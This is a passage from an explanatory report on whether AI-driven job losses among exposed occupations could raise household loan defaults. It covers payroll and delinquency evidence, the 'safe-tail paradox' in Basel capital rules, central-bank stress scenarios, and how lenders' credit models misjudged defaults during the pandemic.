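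The number of young workers in exposed jobs fell because firms hired fewer of them. The rate at which workers left or lost their jobs has fallen since 2022 at every age, and for young workers it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. The difference matters for credit because a layoff interrupts payments on existing loans, while a hiring freeze mainly affects people who have not borrowed much yet. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

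Base salaries changed little with exposure to AI. But the salary data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in the highly paid occupations that tend to be exposed. A bonus that a lender counts in a borrower's debt-to-income ratio could therefore shrink without changing these figures.

### How much of the gap AI explains

The best evidence that AI contributed to the gap comes from how people use it. Anthropic sorts Claude conversations by whether people hand a task over to the AI or use it to help them do the task, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment with both kinds of use. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people hand tasks over, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in such use. Use of AI as a helper had no clear link with young workers' employment and was associated with slightly faster employment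 growth for workers over 40. High interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern.

Still, the researchers describe their results as facts about employment, not as estimates of AI's effect. Young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved the difference to 9 points, which could more easily have arisen by chance. It's hard to know which figure is better. The smaller one is better if graduates have had trouble for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

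Some of the decline also reversed an earlier boom. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to other occupations between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when many office workers could work from home, and have since lost about 30. Reversing that gain accounts for roughly 13 points of the fall, which leaves about 17 to explain.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. It was 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024 in the government's large American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points at ADP's firms over a comparable period. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so the 19% figure may not apply to a lender whose young customers mostly work for small businesses.

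Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, dispute the timing. They used unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the probability that a worker in each of 22 broad occupation groups was claiming benefits. This probability is typically 20% to 80% lower for an occupation fully exposed to AI than for an unexposed one. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some quarters from 2023 to 2025.

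The change closely followed the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases. Once Frank and colleagues allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, the period after ChatGPT explained almost nothing more. In the LinkedIn profiles of more than 10 million people, they also found that graduates from 2021 onward were less likely to take exposed jobs than earlier graduates. This difference also appeared before late 2022.

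Unemployment claims miss people who have never had a job, so this part of the study can't rule out the hiring effect in the payroll data. The LinkedIn results cover new graduates, but only include jobs started by December 2024. The payroll gap kept widening for another 18 months, while interest rates were steady or falling. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates left the payroll estimate almost unchanged, although that sensitivity was measured before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. The two studies suggest that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom started the decline. Those causes don't explain as well why it continued among young workers, and AI is one of the remaining possible explanations.

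European studies show less sign of an effect. Frank and colleagues cite Danish research that found no measurable effect on earnings, even in workplaces where nearly everyone uses chatbots. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the effects in Denmark at less than 1%. A European lender therefore has little reason to adjust its models using the American figures.

The unemployment data matter to lenders even if AI played no part in the change. A scorecard built on loans from 2015 to 2021 would reflect a period when people in exposed occupations seldom claimed unemployment benefits. That advantage has since narrowed, so the scorecard's PDs for these borrowers could be too low. How long the error lasts depends on the cause. If high interest rates are to blame, lower rates should restore some of the advantage, but an effect of AI could keep growing.

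### Missed payments in 2026

*NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter* (Derby, 2026) reported that borrowers were behind on 5% of US household debt in the third quarter of 2026, up from 4.7% in the second. The share was about the same as before the pandemic and far below its level in the financial crisis. New early delinquencies increased for mortgages and car loans, while the flow into serious delinquency (at least 90 days late) slowed for credit cards and student loans. The figures come from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which tracks a sample of Equifax credit reports.

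The total depends heavily on student loans, 10.9% of which were seriously delinquent in the third quarter. The New York Fed's *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit* (2026) put student debt at $1.65 trillion at the end of June. If it stayed near that level, about $180 billion was seriously delinquent in the third quarter, out of roughly $955 billion of household debt that was late by any amount. Student loans would then make up at least 19% of late debt, compared with about 9% of all household debt.

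The share of credit card balances at least 90 days late rose from 7.6% in late 2022 to 12.8% in early 2026. *How Distressed Are Consumers?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, traces the rise since 2024 to old debts that lenders had already written off. From 2004 to 2012, lenders were still reporting about 40% of such debts to the credit bureaus a year after writing them off. By 2024, they were reporting 80%. This longer reporting can increase late balances even if no more borrowers fall behind than before, and the rate of new card delinquencies has been high but roughly stable since 2024.

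### Who is behind, and why

Borrowers aged 18 to 29 had the highest delinquency rate of any age group in the third quarter of 2025, at about 5%, more than double the rate a year earlier, according to NewsNation's *Household debt hits record $18.6T as delinquencies remain elevated*. NewsNation attributes much of the strain to student loans, so the increase is not clear evidence of an AI effect, even though this age group includes the workers with the employment gap.

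The federal government paused student loan payments during the pandemic, and for about a year after payments resumed, missed payments did not appear on credit reports. The flow of student loans into serious delinquency then jumped from 0.7% at the end of 2024 to 16.2% at the end of 2025, while other types of loan barely changed, according to the New York Fed's *Household Debt Balances Grow Modestly; Early Delinquencies Level Out for Non-Housing Debts* (2026). Job losses could hardly have caused such a jump in student loans alone. Some of these borrowers may have stopped paying because they couldn't find a professional job, but the total doesn't count them separately.

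Repayment has worsened mostly among lower-income borrowers. The share of mortgages at least 90 days late in the poorest zip codes rose from 0.5% in 2021 to 3.0% at the end of 2025, according to MNI's *Lower Income US Borrowers See Rise In Delinquencies*, while the share in the richest zip codes stayed historically low. Measuring from 2021 exaggerates the rise, because pandemic relief let many borrowers postpone payments without becoming delinquent.

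Card delinquencies show a similar divide. Lee, Mangrum and colleagues compared neighborhoods by income and cards by issue date in *A Look at the Wider Divide in Credit Card Delinquency by Income* (2026), which EconoTimes summarizes in *New York Fed links wider credit card distress gap to pandemic lending* (2026). Lenders appear to have relaxed their standards during the pandemic, and the median credit score of people getting new cards fell from 699 in 2017–2019 to 688 in 2020–2022. Cards from the later period contributed heavily to the new serious delinquencies of 2023 and early 2024. But Lee and colleagues think most of the rise probably came from economic conditions, including the end of pandemic support and higher prices and borrowing costs.

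If AI were the main reason missed payments rose, they should have risen most among well-paid office workers, whose jobs are the most exposed to it. *Americans With Higher Incomes Are Starting to Fall Behind on Payments* (Moise, 2026) reported in February that financial stress was spreading, a hint of trouble beyond the poorest borrowers. But borrowers with higher incomes can fall behind for many reasons, and neighborhood averages may hide missed payments by young professionals who rent in poorer areas.

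Interest rates are the hardest of these causes to separate from AI. Higher rates make card balances and new loans more expensive, and if Frank and colleagues are right, they also weakened the occupations exposed to AI. They could therefore make workers in those occupations miss more payments even if AI had no effect on their jobs.

National totals couldn't reveal a modest AI effect anyway. The two most exposed groups of occupations had about 57% of the jobs held by workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022. Employment in those occupations then fell 21 percentage points behind the other groups, leaving a shortfall of about 12% of the age group's jobs. Because workers that age are less than a tenth of the ADP sample, the missing jobs come to at most about 1.2% of all jobs in it. If one in five of the people who would have had those jobs defaulted as a result, the default rate among all workers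 would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point. The rate by amount owed would rise by less, because young people tend to have smaller debts. The New York Fed's total has moved by more than that, 0.3 points, in a single quarter.

### Joining job records to loan records

ADP's records contain each worker's occupation, age and pay but not their debts, and the New York Fed's panel of debts and missed payments lacks occupations because credit reports don't include them. Comparing places partly makes up for this gap. The New York Fed's *CDIAC Regional Economic Presentation* (2026) reported in March that mortgage delinquencies were rising fastest in lower-income areas and in regions with weakening job markets. But people in any area do many kinds of work, and a local job market can weaken for reasons unrelated to AI.

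A proper test would link these records person by person. Researchers would need each borrower's occupation before any job loss, monthly income, and the date of the first missed payment on each loan. Payroll records alone aren't enough, because workers disappear from them when they leave a firm. Unemployment claims or bank deposits could track workers after they leave, much as Ganong and Noel used bank accounts to follow mortgage borrowers. The test should compare workers who are more and less exposed to AI but are the same age, with similar credit scores and loans from the same year. It should also analyze student loans separately and account for the interest rate on each debt.

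The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances comes close. Every three years, the Fed asks a new sample of families about both their work and their debts. According to *The Federal Reserve Counted America's Wealth and Found a Fifth of Families* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post about the latest survey, late loan payments rose from 12.2% to 19.6%. The previous survey was in 2022, when the student loan pause was still in force, so the comparison has the same problem as the credit reports. The survey also covers only several thousand families, probably too few to study young people in exposed jobs separately.

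A large lender could try a rougher version with its own files by matching the occupation on each application to an exposure index. If the true default rates were 3.1% for one group and 4% for the other, the lender would need about 6,600 borrowers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many lenders have that many borrowers, but perhaps not that many young professionals with loans old enough to judge. Job titles are also messy, and even in ADP's records about 30% of workers have none. The lender would also know only the job each borrower had when applying.

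### Which borrowers are affected first

So far the employment gap is among young people, who owe relatively little. A 23-year-old applying for a first credit card may have only a year or two of credit history, so a lender that uses job information has to rely on it more than it would for an older applicant. Young people who do get a professional job seem no more likely to lose it than before. Those in trouble are more often people who took out a student loan or opened a card in college expecting to get such a job. A lender that approves students partly on their future earnings therefore has more reason to worry than one that waits until they have a pay slip.

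The gap may also move up the age range. People who were 22 to 25 when ChatGPT came out were between 25 and 29 in June 2026. Among 26- to 30-year-olds at firms that ADP has followed since 2018, the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen about 5 points behind the least exposed, a difference that could be due to chance. At the larger set of firms followed since 2021, the difference was about 7 points, which is less likely to be due to chance. Many people in this age group are taking out larger car loans or applying for a first mortgage.

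Mortgages make up about 70% of household debt, and few 22- to 25-year-olds have one. Most mortgage holders are experienced workers, whose employment has followed similar trends in jobs more and less exposed to AI. Lenders have also been selective, with a large majority of recent mortgages going to borrowers with credit scores above 760 (McBride 2026, *Q3 NY Fed Report*). To project heavy losses among these borrowers, a forecaster has to assume layoffs or pay cuts that do not yet appear in the payroll data.

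But their default rate could stay the same while their risk changed. Firms are laying off fewer workers and also hiring fewer, so an experienced worker is less likely to lose a job but may take longer to find another. Take the earlier example of a professional with a 4% chance of losing income, a 30% default rate after losing it and a 2% default rate otherwise. If the chance of losing income fell to 3% and the default rate afterward rose to 40%, the PD would still be 3.1%, and the lender would see nothing unusual. If layoffs then increased and the chance of losing income reached 6%, the PD would be 4.3%, compared with 3.7% if new jobs were as easy to find as before.

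## Why low-risk borrowers may carry the largest unmodeled risk

Lenders worry least about experienced professionals with stable jobs. *The Safe-Tail Paradox* (Hurlin and Pérignon, 2026) argues that these borrowers are also the most exposed to income losses caused by AI. The "safe tail" is the part of a bank's loan book with the lowest probabilities of default (PDs). Banks hold the least capital against these loans. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything.

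### From a stable job to an exposed one

A credit model gives a low probability of default to someone with a high income and stable employment. People like this tend to work in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. If AI replaces them or holds down their pay, they become less able to repay, and the extra risk builds up among the loans the model rates safest. The bank could not detect this risk from the model's data, because the exposed occupations were secure during the years those data cover.

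The claim that higher-paid jobs tend to be more exposed to AI is well supported, because the exposure indices agree on it. Pay is a less reliable guide to an individual borrower's exposure, since a surgeon may earn more than a financial analyst and be much less exposed.

The weak step in this argument is the one from AI exposure to lost income. Hurlin and Pérignon write only that exposure "can weaken repayment capacity", and the US payroll data show little sign of such losses among experienced workers so far. AI could even make some of these borrowers safer by raising their productivity and pay. The paradox is therefore a warning about where losses would fall if AI reduced professional incomes, not evidence that it is doing so.

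Banks have already made a similar adjustment for companies. In *Headwind or tailwind?*, Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues (2026) studied banks' own estimates of the probability of default (PD) for private firms in four large euro-area economies. As public attention to AI rose after ChatGPT's release, banks lowered the PDs of firms in highly exposed industries by about 5%. But the change was less favorable for firms that had been market leaders than for their competitors, which narrowed the leaders' advantage. This reordering helped predict later credit problems beyond what the banks' average PDs predicted. Exposure therefore made past strength a less reliable sign of safety. A household scorecard with fixed points for occupation and income can't adjust in this way until someone changes the points.

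### A stress test on French mortgages

Hurlin and Pérignon designed a borrower-by-borrower stress test and applied it to a portfolio of artificial loans designed to resemble French home loans. When AI use spreads in the test, required capital rises six times as much for the safest class of borrowers as for the riskiest. No bank has observed this difference, which comes from a hypothetical future and depends on how strongly AI affects incomes in the test.

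Any test of this kind has to convert exposure to AI into a chance of losing income, and then into a probability of default (PD). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe borrower has a 1% chance of losing their income within a year. If 8% of these borrowers default after losing their income and 0.02% default otherwise, the PD is 0.1%. If AI raised the chance of losing income to 3.5%, the PD would be 0.3%. Pay cuts would need a separate calculation, since they raise a household's debt-to-income ratio without anyone losing a job.

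HEC Paris' *How AI creates blind spots in stress tests* summarizes an op-ed in which Hurlin and Pérignon argue that traditional stress tests underestimate these risks and should include the AI exposure of borrowers' occupations. A traditional test usually starts with a recession, and the bank estimates how higher unemployment and lower house prices would affect defaults. If the bank bases these estimates on past recessions, it assumes that the next job losses will hit the same kinds of people as before.

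### Why capital rises fastest on the safest loans

Part of the paradox comes from the capital rules themselves. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, sets a formula for banks that have permission to use their own PDs. For a mortgage that isn't in default, the capital requirement K, as a share of the loan, is:

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD]

LGD (loss given default) is the share of the loan the bank loses if the borrower defaults. N is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a point on the bell curve into a probability, and G is its inverse. R is the correlation between borrowers, which the rules set at 0.15 for mortgages.

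The formula treats each borrower's finances as a single number that depends partly on the economy and partly on personal luck. The borrower defaults if the number falls below a threshold, G(PD). R determines how much the number depends on the economy. The N(...) term gives the default rate in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse. The formula then subtracts the PD, because the bank is supposed to use interest and provisions to cover ordinary losses.

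In a hypothetical example, a bank holds two $300,000 mortgages, one with a PD of 0.1% and the other with a PD of 2%, and loses 20% of the balance in a default. Each PD then rises by 0.2 percentage points.

| | Safer loan | Riskier loan |
|---|---|---|
| PD before | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Default rate in the very bad year | 2.0% | 17.6% |
| Capital required | $1,140 | $9,380 |
| PD after | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Default rate in the very bad year | 4.6% | 18.8% |
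| Capital required | $2,600 | $9,940 |
| Added capital | $1,460 | $560 |

The same increase in PD adds about 2.6 times as much capital to the safer loan as to the riskier one. The assumed loss of 20% doesn't affect this ratio, because it multiplies both amounts. The increases differ because capital rises steeply with PD when PD is very low and more slowly as it gets higher. An extra 0.2 percentage points triples the safer borrower's PD but raises the riskier borrower's by only a tenth.

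Different assumptions could raise the ratio from 2.6 to six. If both PDs rose by 0.2 points, the riskier loan would have to start with a PD of about 7%. Alternatively, the safer borrower's PD could rise by 0.55 points while the riskier borrower's rose by 0.2. This fits the paradox better because it assumes that AI affects safe borrowers more. The ratio also depends on whether the increases are measured in dollars or percent. In the table, the requirement rises by 128% for the safer loan and 6% for the riskier one, a ratio of about 21.

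The fixed correlation could be a larger problem than the PDs. A value of 0.15 implies that borrowers default mostly for individual reasons. If AI threatened the jobs of many accountants, programmers and analysts at once, their defaults would be more closely linked than that. With a correlation of 0.25, the safer loan would need $2,170 of capital even at its original PD of 0.1%, nearly double the $1,140 in the table. A bank could predict the average default rate correctly and still hold too little capital for a year in which many of these borrowers defaulted together.

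These calculations apply more to European banks that use their own models than to most US banks, which generally use fixed risk weights for mortgages. A US bank's required capital wouldn't rise just because a borrower's PD rose. Even under the Basel formula, required capital rises only when the bank raises its PD estimates, which are meant to reflect long-run averages. If the bank's model has no information on AI exposure, the bank could keep reporting $1,140 of required capital when $2,600 would be appropriate.

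### How large a shock would exhaust the capital

Safe loans matter partly because banks have so many of them. A bank with $10 billion of the safer mortgages and $1 billion of the riskier ones needs about $69 million of capital for the two groups combined. Adding 0.2 points to every PD would raise that by $50 million, $48.5 million of it for the safer loans. If a recession doubled every PD instead, the requirement would rise by only about $42 million, even though the riskier borrowers' PD would reach 4%. A bank could therefore pass an ordinary recession test and still need more capital in a mild AI shock.

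The extra 0.2 points would cost this bank about $4.4 million a year in expected losses on $11 billion of loans, much less than the added capital. The bank would have time to raise interest rates on new loans or keep more of its profits if it noticed the change.

Exhausting the capital held against the safer loans would take a much larger shock. About 2% of them would have to default in one year, 20 times the normal rate. If 8% of borrowers who lose their income default, about a quarter of all borrowers with these loans would have to lose their income that year. If 24% default, the share needed falls to about 8%, and if falling house prices also double the bank's loss on each default, it falls to about 4%. The danger is therefore greatest when job losses, long job searches and falling house prices coincide.

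### A scenario with sound loans and lost incomes

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. The firm presents the piece, written as if from June 2028, as a scenario and not a prediction. In it, companies use AI to replace office workers, who then spend less. Other companies lose sales and cut costs by replacing more workers. US unemployment passes 10%, and well-paid borrowers with excellent credit scores begin to struggle with their mortgages.

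The scenario contrasts these loans with the subprime mortgages of the 2000s, many of which were unsound from the start. In its version of 2028, lenders had checked incomes properly and borrowers could afford their loans when they took them out, but their incomes later fell. This kind of concept shift is especially hard for a credit model to handle, because better documents at the time of application wouldn't have helped. Recent mortgage borrowers' high scores are usually a reason for confidence, but they would offer little reassurance if the borrowers had lost the income that supported those scores.

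Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied the same month that businesses adopt new technologies gradually, however fast the technology improves. It argued that replacing office workers on a large scale would also take a great deal of computing power, and if demand pushed up the price of computing, human workers would remain cheaper for some tasks. It cited rising job postings for software engineers, one of the occupations that should have been shrinking if the scenario were right. It also argued that higher productivity lowers prices and creates demand elsewhere, which the scenario's downward spiral largely leaves out.

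Citadel Securities' points are mainly about whether mass job losses will happen, and matter less for estimating what a lender would lose if, say, 5% of its professional borrowers lost their incomes in a year. A downturn limited to a few occupations could hurt a lender that specializes in them even if unemployment stayed well below 10%. Job postings are also weak evidence about such losses, since firms can advertise for some engineers while cutting others.

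### What could keep these borrowers paying

Both the paradox and the Citrini scenario start with lost income, but well-paid households often have ways to keep paying for a while. They may have home equity, savings, a second earner or severance pay, and they may find another job. A model fitted to past borrowers already includes the average effect of these protections, because borrowers who had them defaulted less often. The risk these households carry in an AI shock depends on how well the protections would work then.

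Home equity protects the lender more reliably than it protects the borrower's income. Suppose a household bought a $375,000 home with a $300,000 mortgage. If the price falls by 15% and selling costs 6%, a sale still raises about $299,600, almost enough to repay the original loan. A household with the same mortgage but a 10% down payment would be about $34,000 short. Many defaulters in Ganong and Noel's data had homes worth more than their loans, so equity doesn't guarantee that people keep paying. The protection would also weaken if many professionals in the same city had to sell at once.

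Savings and severance mostly delay default. Suppose a family has $40,000, including severance, and needs $5,500 a month. With no income, the money lasts a little over seven months. If a second earner brings home $3,000 a month, it lasts 16 months. In that case, the family may never default if the laid-off earner finds work before the money runs out. Otherwise, the default comes well after the 12 months that a typical PD covers. US unemployment benefits are capped, so they replace a smaller share of a professional's pay than of a low-paid worker's.

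A second income helps less if the household needed both salaries to qualify for the mortgage. If two earners each have a 3.5% chance of losing their income, and the risks are independent, there is about a 0.1% chance that both do and a 6.9% chance that at least one does, nearly double the risk for a single earner. Couples who work in similar occupations are also more likely to lose their jobs in the same year. If one earner's loss raised the other's chance to 20%, both would lose their incomes in about 0.7% of households, roughly six times as often as with independent risks.

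AI probably threatens borrowers' ability to find another job more than it threatens their other protections. In an ordinary layoff, an accountant can look for accounting work at another firm. If many firms are replacing accountants with AI, the search may take longer or end in a lower-paid job. The federal survey of displaced workers can't show how these accountants would do, because it covers job losses of every kind.

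US households have a lighter debt burden than before the 2008 financial crisis. In *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*, the economist Furman (2026) reports that household debt is 66% of GDP, down from a peak of 98%, and that debt payments take about 11% of income, down from 16%. Furman argues that an AI bust probably wouldn't become a similar crisis, partly because lenders and regulators are already nervous. The debt figures are reassuring about the average household, but a recent buyer with a large mortgage may have little spare income.

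An AI bust also differs from the Citrini scenario. In a bust, share prices and investment fall because AI companies disappoint their investors, whereas in the Citrini scenario AI works well enough to replace office workers. Debt could even stay low relative to GDP in that scenario if output kept growing while wages fell. The low ratio would then be a poor guide to whether borrowers could repay.

### What central banks have modeled

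The Bank of England began planning for a shock to jobs soon after the Citrini scenario appeared. Bloomberg Law's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported on March 5 that the Bank would model the economic and financial effects of a full-blown AI shock, amid fears of large job losses. A person familiar with the matter said the Bank would consider including the results in its bank stress tests to capture a possible surge in household and company defaults.

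The Bank confirmed part of this on April 1, in a letter to the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee, which had urged it to run AI-specific stress tests. In the letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the deputy governor for financial stability, wrote that the Bank was analyzing scenarios for AI investment, development and adoption. This work would help ensure that the Bank's wider stress testing covered a broad range of plausible outcomes, she said. Breeden rejected the committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see", but didn't commit the Bank to a test of household defaults caused by AI.

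The first detailed scenario, in the July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), was a fall in share prices after investors decide that AI will be less productive and profitable than they had expected. In the scenario, US share prices fall by 45% over six quarters, the extra interest that companies pay to borrow rises by 3.5 percentage points, and UK output falls by 2.2 points. Higher corporate borrowing costs account for about half of the fall in output, and lower share prices for about 36%.

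The Bank of England concluded that its 2024 and 2025 stress tests had already covered a downturn of this size and that UK banks had been resilient. This is good evidence that banks could withstand an AI bust, but weaker evidence that they could withstand job losses among professionals, because two downturns with the same fall in output can affect very different borrowers. The July analysis left out AI's wider economic effects, including those on the labor market, and the Bank said it would consider them in further work.

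That work may become part of a larger exercise. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg story from October, reported that AI was one option for the Bank's next system-wide test, which would include investors and insurers as well as banks, but that the Bank had not decided. The Bank's current system-wide test, on private markets, includes a fall in AI valuations and slower AI development, so its scenario too is closer to an AI bust than to mass replacement of workers.

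In its November 26 *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England judged UK households resilient overall, although higher interest rates and costs were reducing some households' room to absorb shocks. The Bank will also add advanced AI to a 2027 stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). That test concerns cyberattacks and disrupted services, so a bank could do well in it and still underestimate mortgage default probabilities.

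The November edition of the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also includes a special feature on AI adoption in finance and the real economy. The review's chapter on the economy warns that weaker demand for labor and higher energy costs may strain vulnerable households. Lenders usually look for such households among people with low incomes or heavy debts. To test the safe-tail argument, a central bank would also have to examine well-paid borrowers whose loans currently look sound.

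## How credit models failed in the pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic is the best-documented recent case of a shock to jobs that lenders' past data did not cover. US unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.8% in April, the highest rate since monthly records began in 1948. Credit models then erred in both directions. Defaults fell even though rising unemployment pointed to an increase. After government relief ended, many loans made while defaults were low did worse than lenders had expected.

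### More unemployment, fewer defaults

Banks often use the unemployment rate to forecast losses on a whole loan book. Suppose a card lender loses 3% of its balances a year when unemployment is 3.5%, and in past recessions each extra point of unemployment added half a percentage point to the loss rate. At 14.8% unemployment, its model would predict losses of about 8.7%. That prediction would be an extrapolation, because unemployment peaked at 10% after the financial crisis.

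Losses like these never came, because the government replaced much of the lost income. In March 2020 Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits for about four months and approved payments of up to $1,200 per adult. It also paused payments on federal student loans and gave people with federally backed mortgages a right to forbearance, which let them pause or reduce payments. Lenders could decide what relief to offer on private loans, according to the Philadelphia Fed (2024). The CFPB's *Changes in consumer financial status during the early months of the pandemic* found that fewer people had trouble paying a bill in those months than a year earlier, although many people's finances got worse.

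Relief weakened the link between losing a job and missing payments. The earlier professional's 3.1% PD was based on a 4% chance of losing income. If that chance rises to 15%, a model that still uses the usual default rates with and without a loss of income predicts a PD of 6.2%. But if relief cuts the default rate after a loss of income from 30% to 5%, and the rate for everyone else from 2% to 1%, the true PD is 1.6%. The model then predicts almost four times as many defaults as occur, and a lender that ignored the rise in unemployment and kept the 3.1% estimate would be closer.

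Upstart, the online lending platform, had an error of about that smaller size. Upstart (2022) told investors that defaults on its loans in 2020 were about 50% below expectations. Even loans made well before the pandemic benefited. Those from the second quarter of 2019 had a target return of 8.1% a year, and by mid-2022 Upstart expected them to return 12.4%. Upstart may not have raised its expected defaults to account for unemployment, so a bank whose model did could have overestimated defaults by more.

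Large US banks added heavily to their reserves for loan losses in the first half of 2020 and released much of the money in 2021. Model error explains only part of this, since nobody knew in April 2020 how long relief would last. Banks also used overlays, manual adjustments that staff make to a model's output when they think it misses something. In 2020 an overlay could lower a forecast that left out relief, and in 2021 it could raise one that was based on defaults staying low. But it is hard to judge how large an overlay should be. A bank that halved the 6.2% forecast in the example would still have expected about twice as many defaults as it got.

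### Credit scores that rose during the payment pause

Relief also changed the records that lenders use to judge new applicants. Credit reports showed paused student loans as current and in repayment, not in forbearance, unless the loans were already in default, according to the CFPB's *Credit score transitions during the COVID-19 pandemic*. A borrower who was behind in February 2020 could therefore look up to date a few months later without having paid anything. The CFPB thinks this probably raised such borrowers' scores.

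The CFPB measured how far scores moved using a sample of one in 48 credit records. It sorted people into five tiers by score and checked each person's tier again 12 months later. The earlier period covers starting dates from June 2010 to December 2019, and the pandemic period covers March 2020 to June 2021.

| Tier at the start | Moved up, before | Moved up, pandemic | Moved down, before | Moved down, pandemic |
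|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep subprime (300–579) | 21% | 26% | n/a | n/a |
| Subprime (580–619) | 37% | 43% | 26% | 22% |
| Near-prime (620–659) | 37% | 43% | 24% | 21% |
| Prime (660–719) | 27% | 31% | 17% | 15% |
| Superprime (720–850) | n/a | n/a | 8% | 7% |

The changes are fairly modest, because many people move between tiers in any year. If a lender required a score of 620, about 16% more subprime borrowers than usual would have reached it within 12 months. But the table doesn't include increases within a tier, so it probably understates how much scores rose.

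During the pandemic, higher credit scores led to more credit. The Philadelphia Fed's *Consumer Credit Score Dynamics During the COVID-19 Pandemic and the Great Recession* found that people with low scores gained the most and that many who moved up a risk category got higher card limits and better access to mortgages. Nothing similar happened during the Great Recession.

Some of the improvement was real, since a borrower who used a relief payment to clear a card balance did owe less. But in a score developed before the pandemic, a low balance counts as a sign of steady income and careful habits, and a one-time government payment is evidence of neither. Concept shift has occurred if these borrowers later default more often than others with the same score.

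The effect on a lender would depend on what share of its customers these borrowers made up. Suppose near-prime borrowers normally default at 8%, and those who reached the tier only because of relief default at 14%. If 60 borrowers of the second kind join 1,000 of the first, the overall default rate rises only to 8.3%. If they make up a quarter of a lender's new customers, the default rate among those new customers is 9.5%.

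The evidence on how well people whose scores had risen later repaid their debts is indirect. The CFPB's records end in June 2022, before student loan payments resumed, and the Philadelphia Fed left open whether the gains would last. The figures on later delinquencies for cards issued in the pandemic and on the jump in late student loans don't separate these people from other borrowers. A direct test would compare borrowers who first reached a score of 640 during the pause with those who had reached it before, on the same kind of loan.

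### Upstart's loans from 2021 and 2022

Upstart's record shows what happened to loans made while defaults were unusually low. In August 2022, the company published the target return for the loans made in each quarter and the return it then expected. Both are annual returns across all its loans, before investors' costs.

| Loans made in | Target return | Expected return, mid-2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2020 | 9.3% | 13.5% |
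| Q4 2020 | 9.1% | 11.1% |
| Q1 2021 | 8.4% | 8.2% |
| Q2 2021 | 7.7% | 5.0% |
| Q3 2021 | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| Q4 2021 | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| Q1 2022 | 7.4% | 5.2% |

All 12 of Upstart's loan vintages from 2018 to 2020 were above their target return, and all five later ones were below. Upstart pointed out that someone who had invested equally in every vintage could still expect 9.8% a year, against a target of about 8%. But Upstart had been growing fast, so investors probably had more money in the later vintages.

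An analyst noticed the problem early. S&P Global (2022) reported in March of that year that Wedbush Securities had downgraded Upstart's shares because its 2021 securitizations seemed to be deteriorating faster than those of 2018 to 2020. (In a securitization, investors buy notes that are repaid from a pool of loans.)

Some pools did much worse than first forecast. By March 2024, the rating agency Morningstar DBRS (2024) had raised its expected loss on one 2022 pool from 14.65% of the balance to 33.75%. Losses had already used up the pool's reserve account and the extra loans meant to protect investors. Three pools from 2021 also lost more than DBRS had expected, but they had enough protection left to support their ratings. All noteholders in one of these 2021 pools had been repaid by April 2026, according to the rating agency KBRA (2026). A default model can therefore be badly wrong without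 causing losses for every investor who relied on it.

In its annual report for 2022, Upstart listed as a risk that it had gathered most of its data and developed its models either during a long period of growth or during the pandemic, when the government was supporting the economy. Models trained on such data can underestimate defaults. In a hypothetical example, if borrowers normally default at 8% but defaulted at 4% during the relief period, a model trained on equal numbers of loans from each period would predict 6%. If defaults returned to 8%, they would be a third higher than predicted. If the economy were worse than usual and defaults reached 10%, they would be two-thirds higher.

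It is hard to tell how much each source contributed to Upstart's miss. US inflation was still 6.5% in December 2022, and no training period after 2012 would have prepared a model for that. Upstart also had to change its models in the third quarter of 2021 because fraud had increased, and it attributed part of the rise in defaults to a riskier mix of borrowers. At other lenders, delinquencies on personal loans, cards and car loans similarly fell quickly in early 2021 and returned to earlier levels or higher in 2022. In *Upstart Q4 & FY2022* (Girouard, 2023), Upstart's chief executive compared the withdrawal of relief to "a simulated recession" for its borrowers.

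Girouard had argued the year before that the model still ranked borrowers well and that the economy had raised or lowered default rates for all loans, which would be close to prior shift. As evidence, *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model* (Girouard, 2022) gives default rates for almost two million loans. Annual rates ranged from 0.7% in Upstart's safest grade to 11.5% in its riskiest, but only from 3.6% in the highest group of FICO scores to 10.7% in the lowest.

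This evidence combines loans from 2018 to 2021, so it can't show whether the ranking got worse in 2021. The comparison with FICO is also skewed in Upstart's favor, because Upstart presumably approved people with low FICO scores only when its own model predicted from other information that they would repay. Those borrowers would default less often than other people with the same FICO scores.

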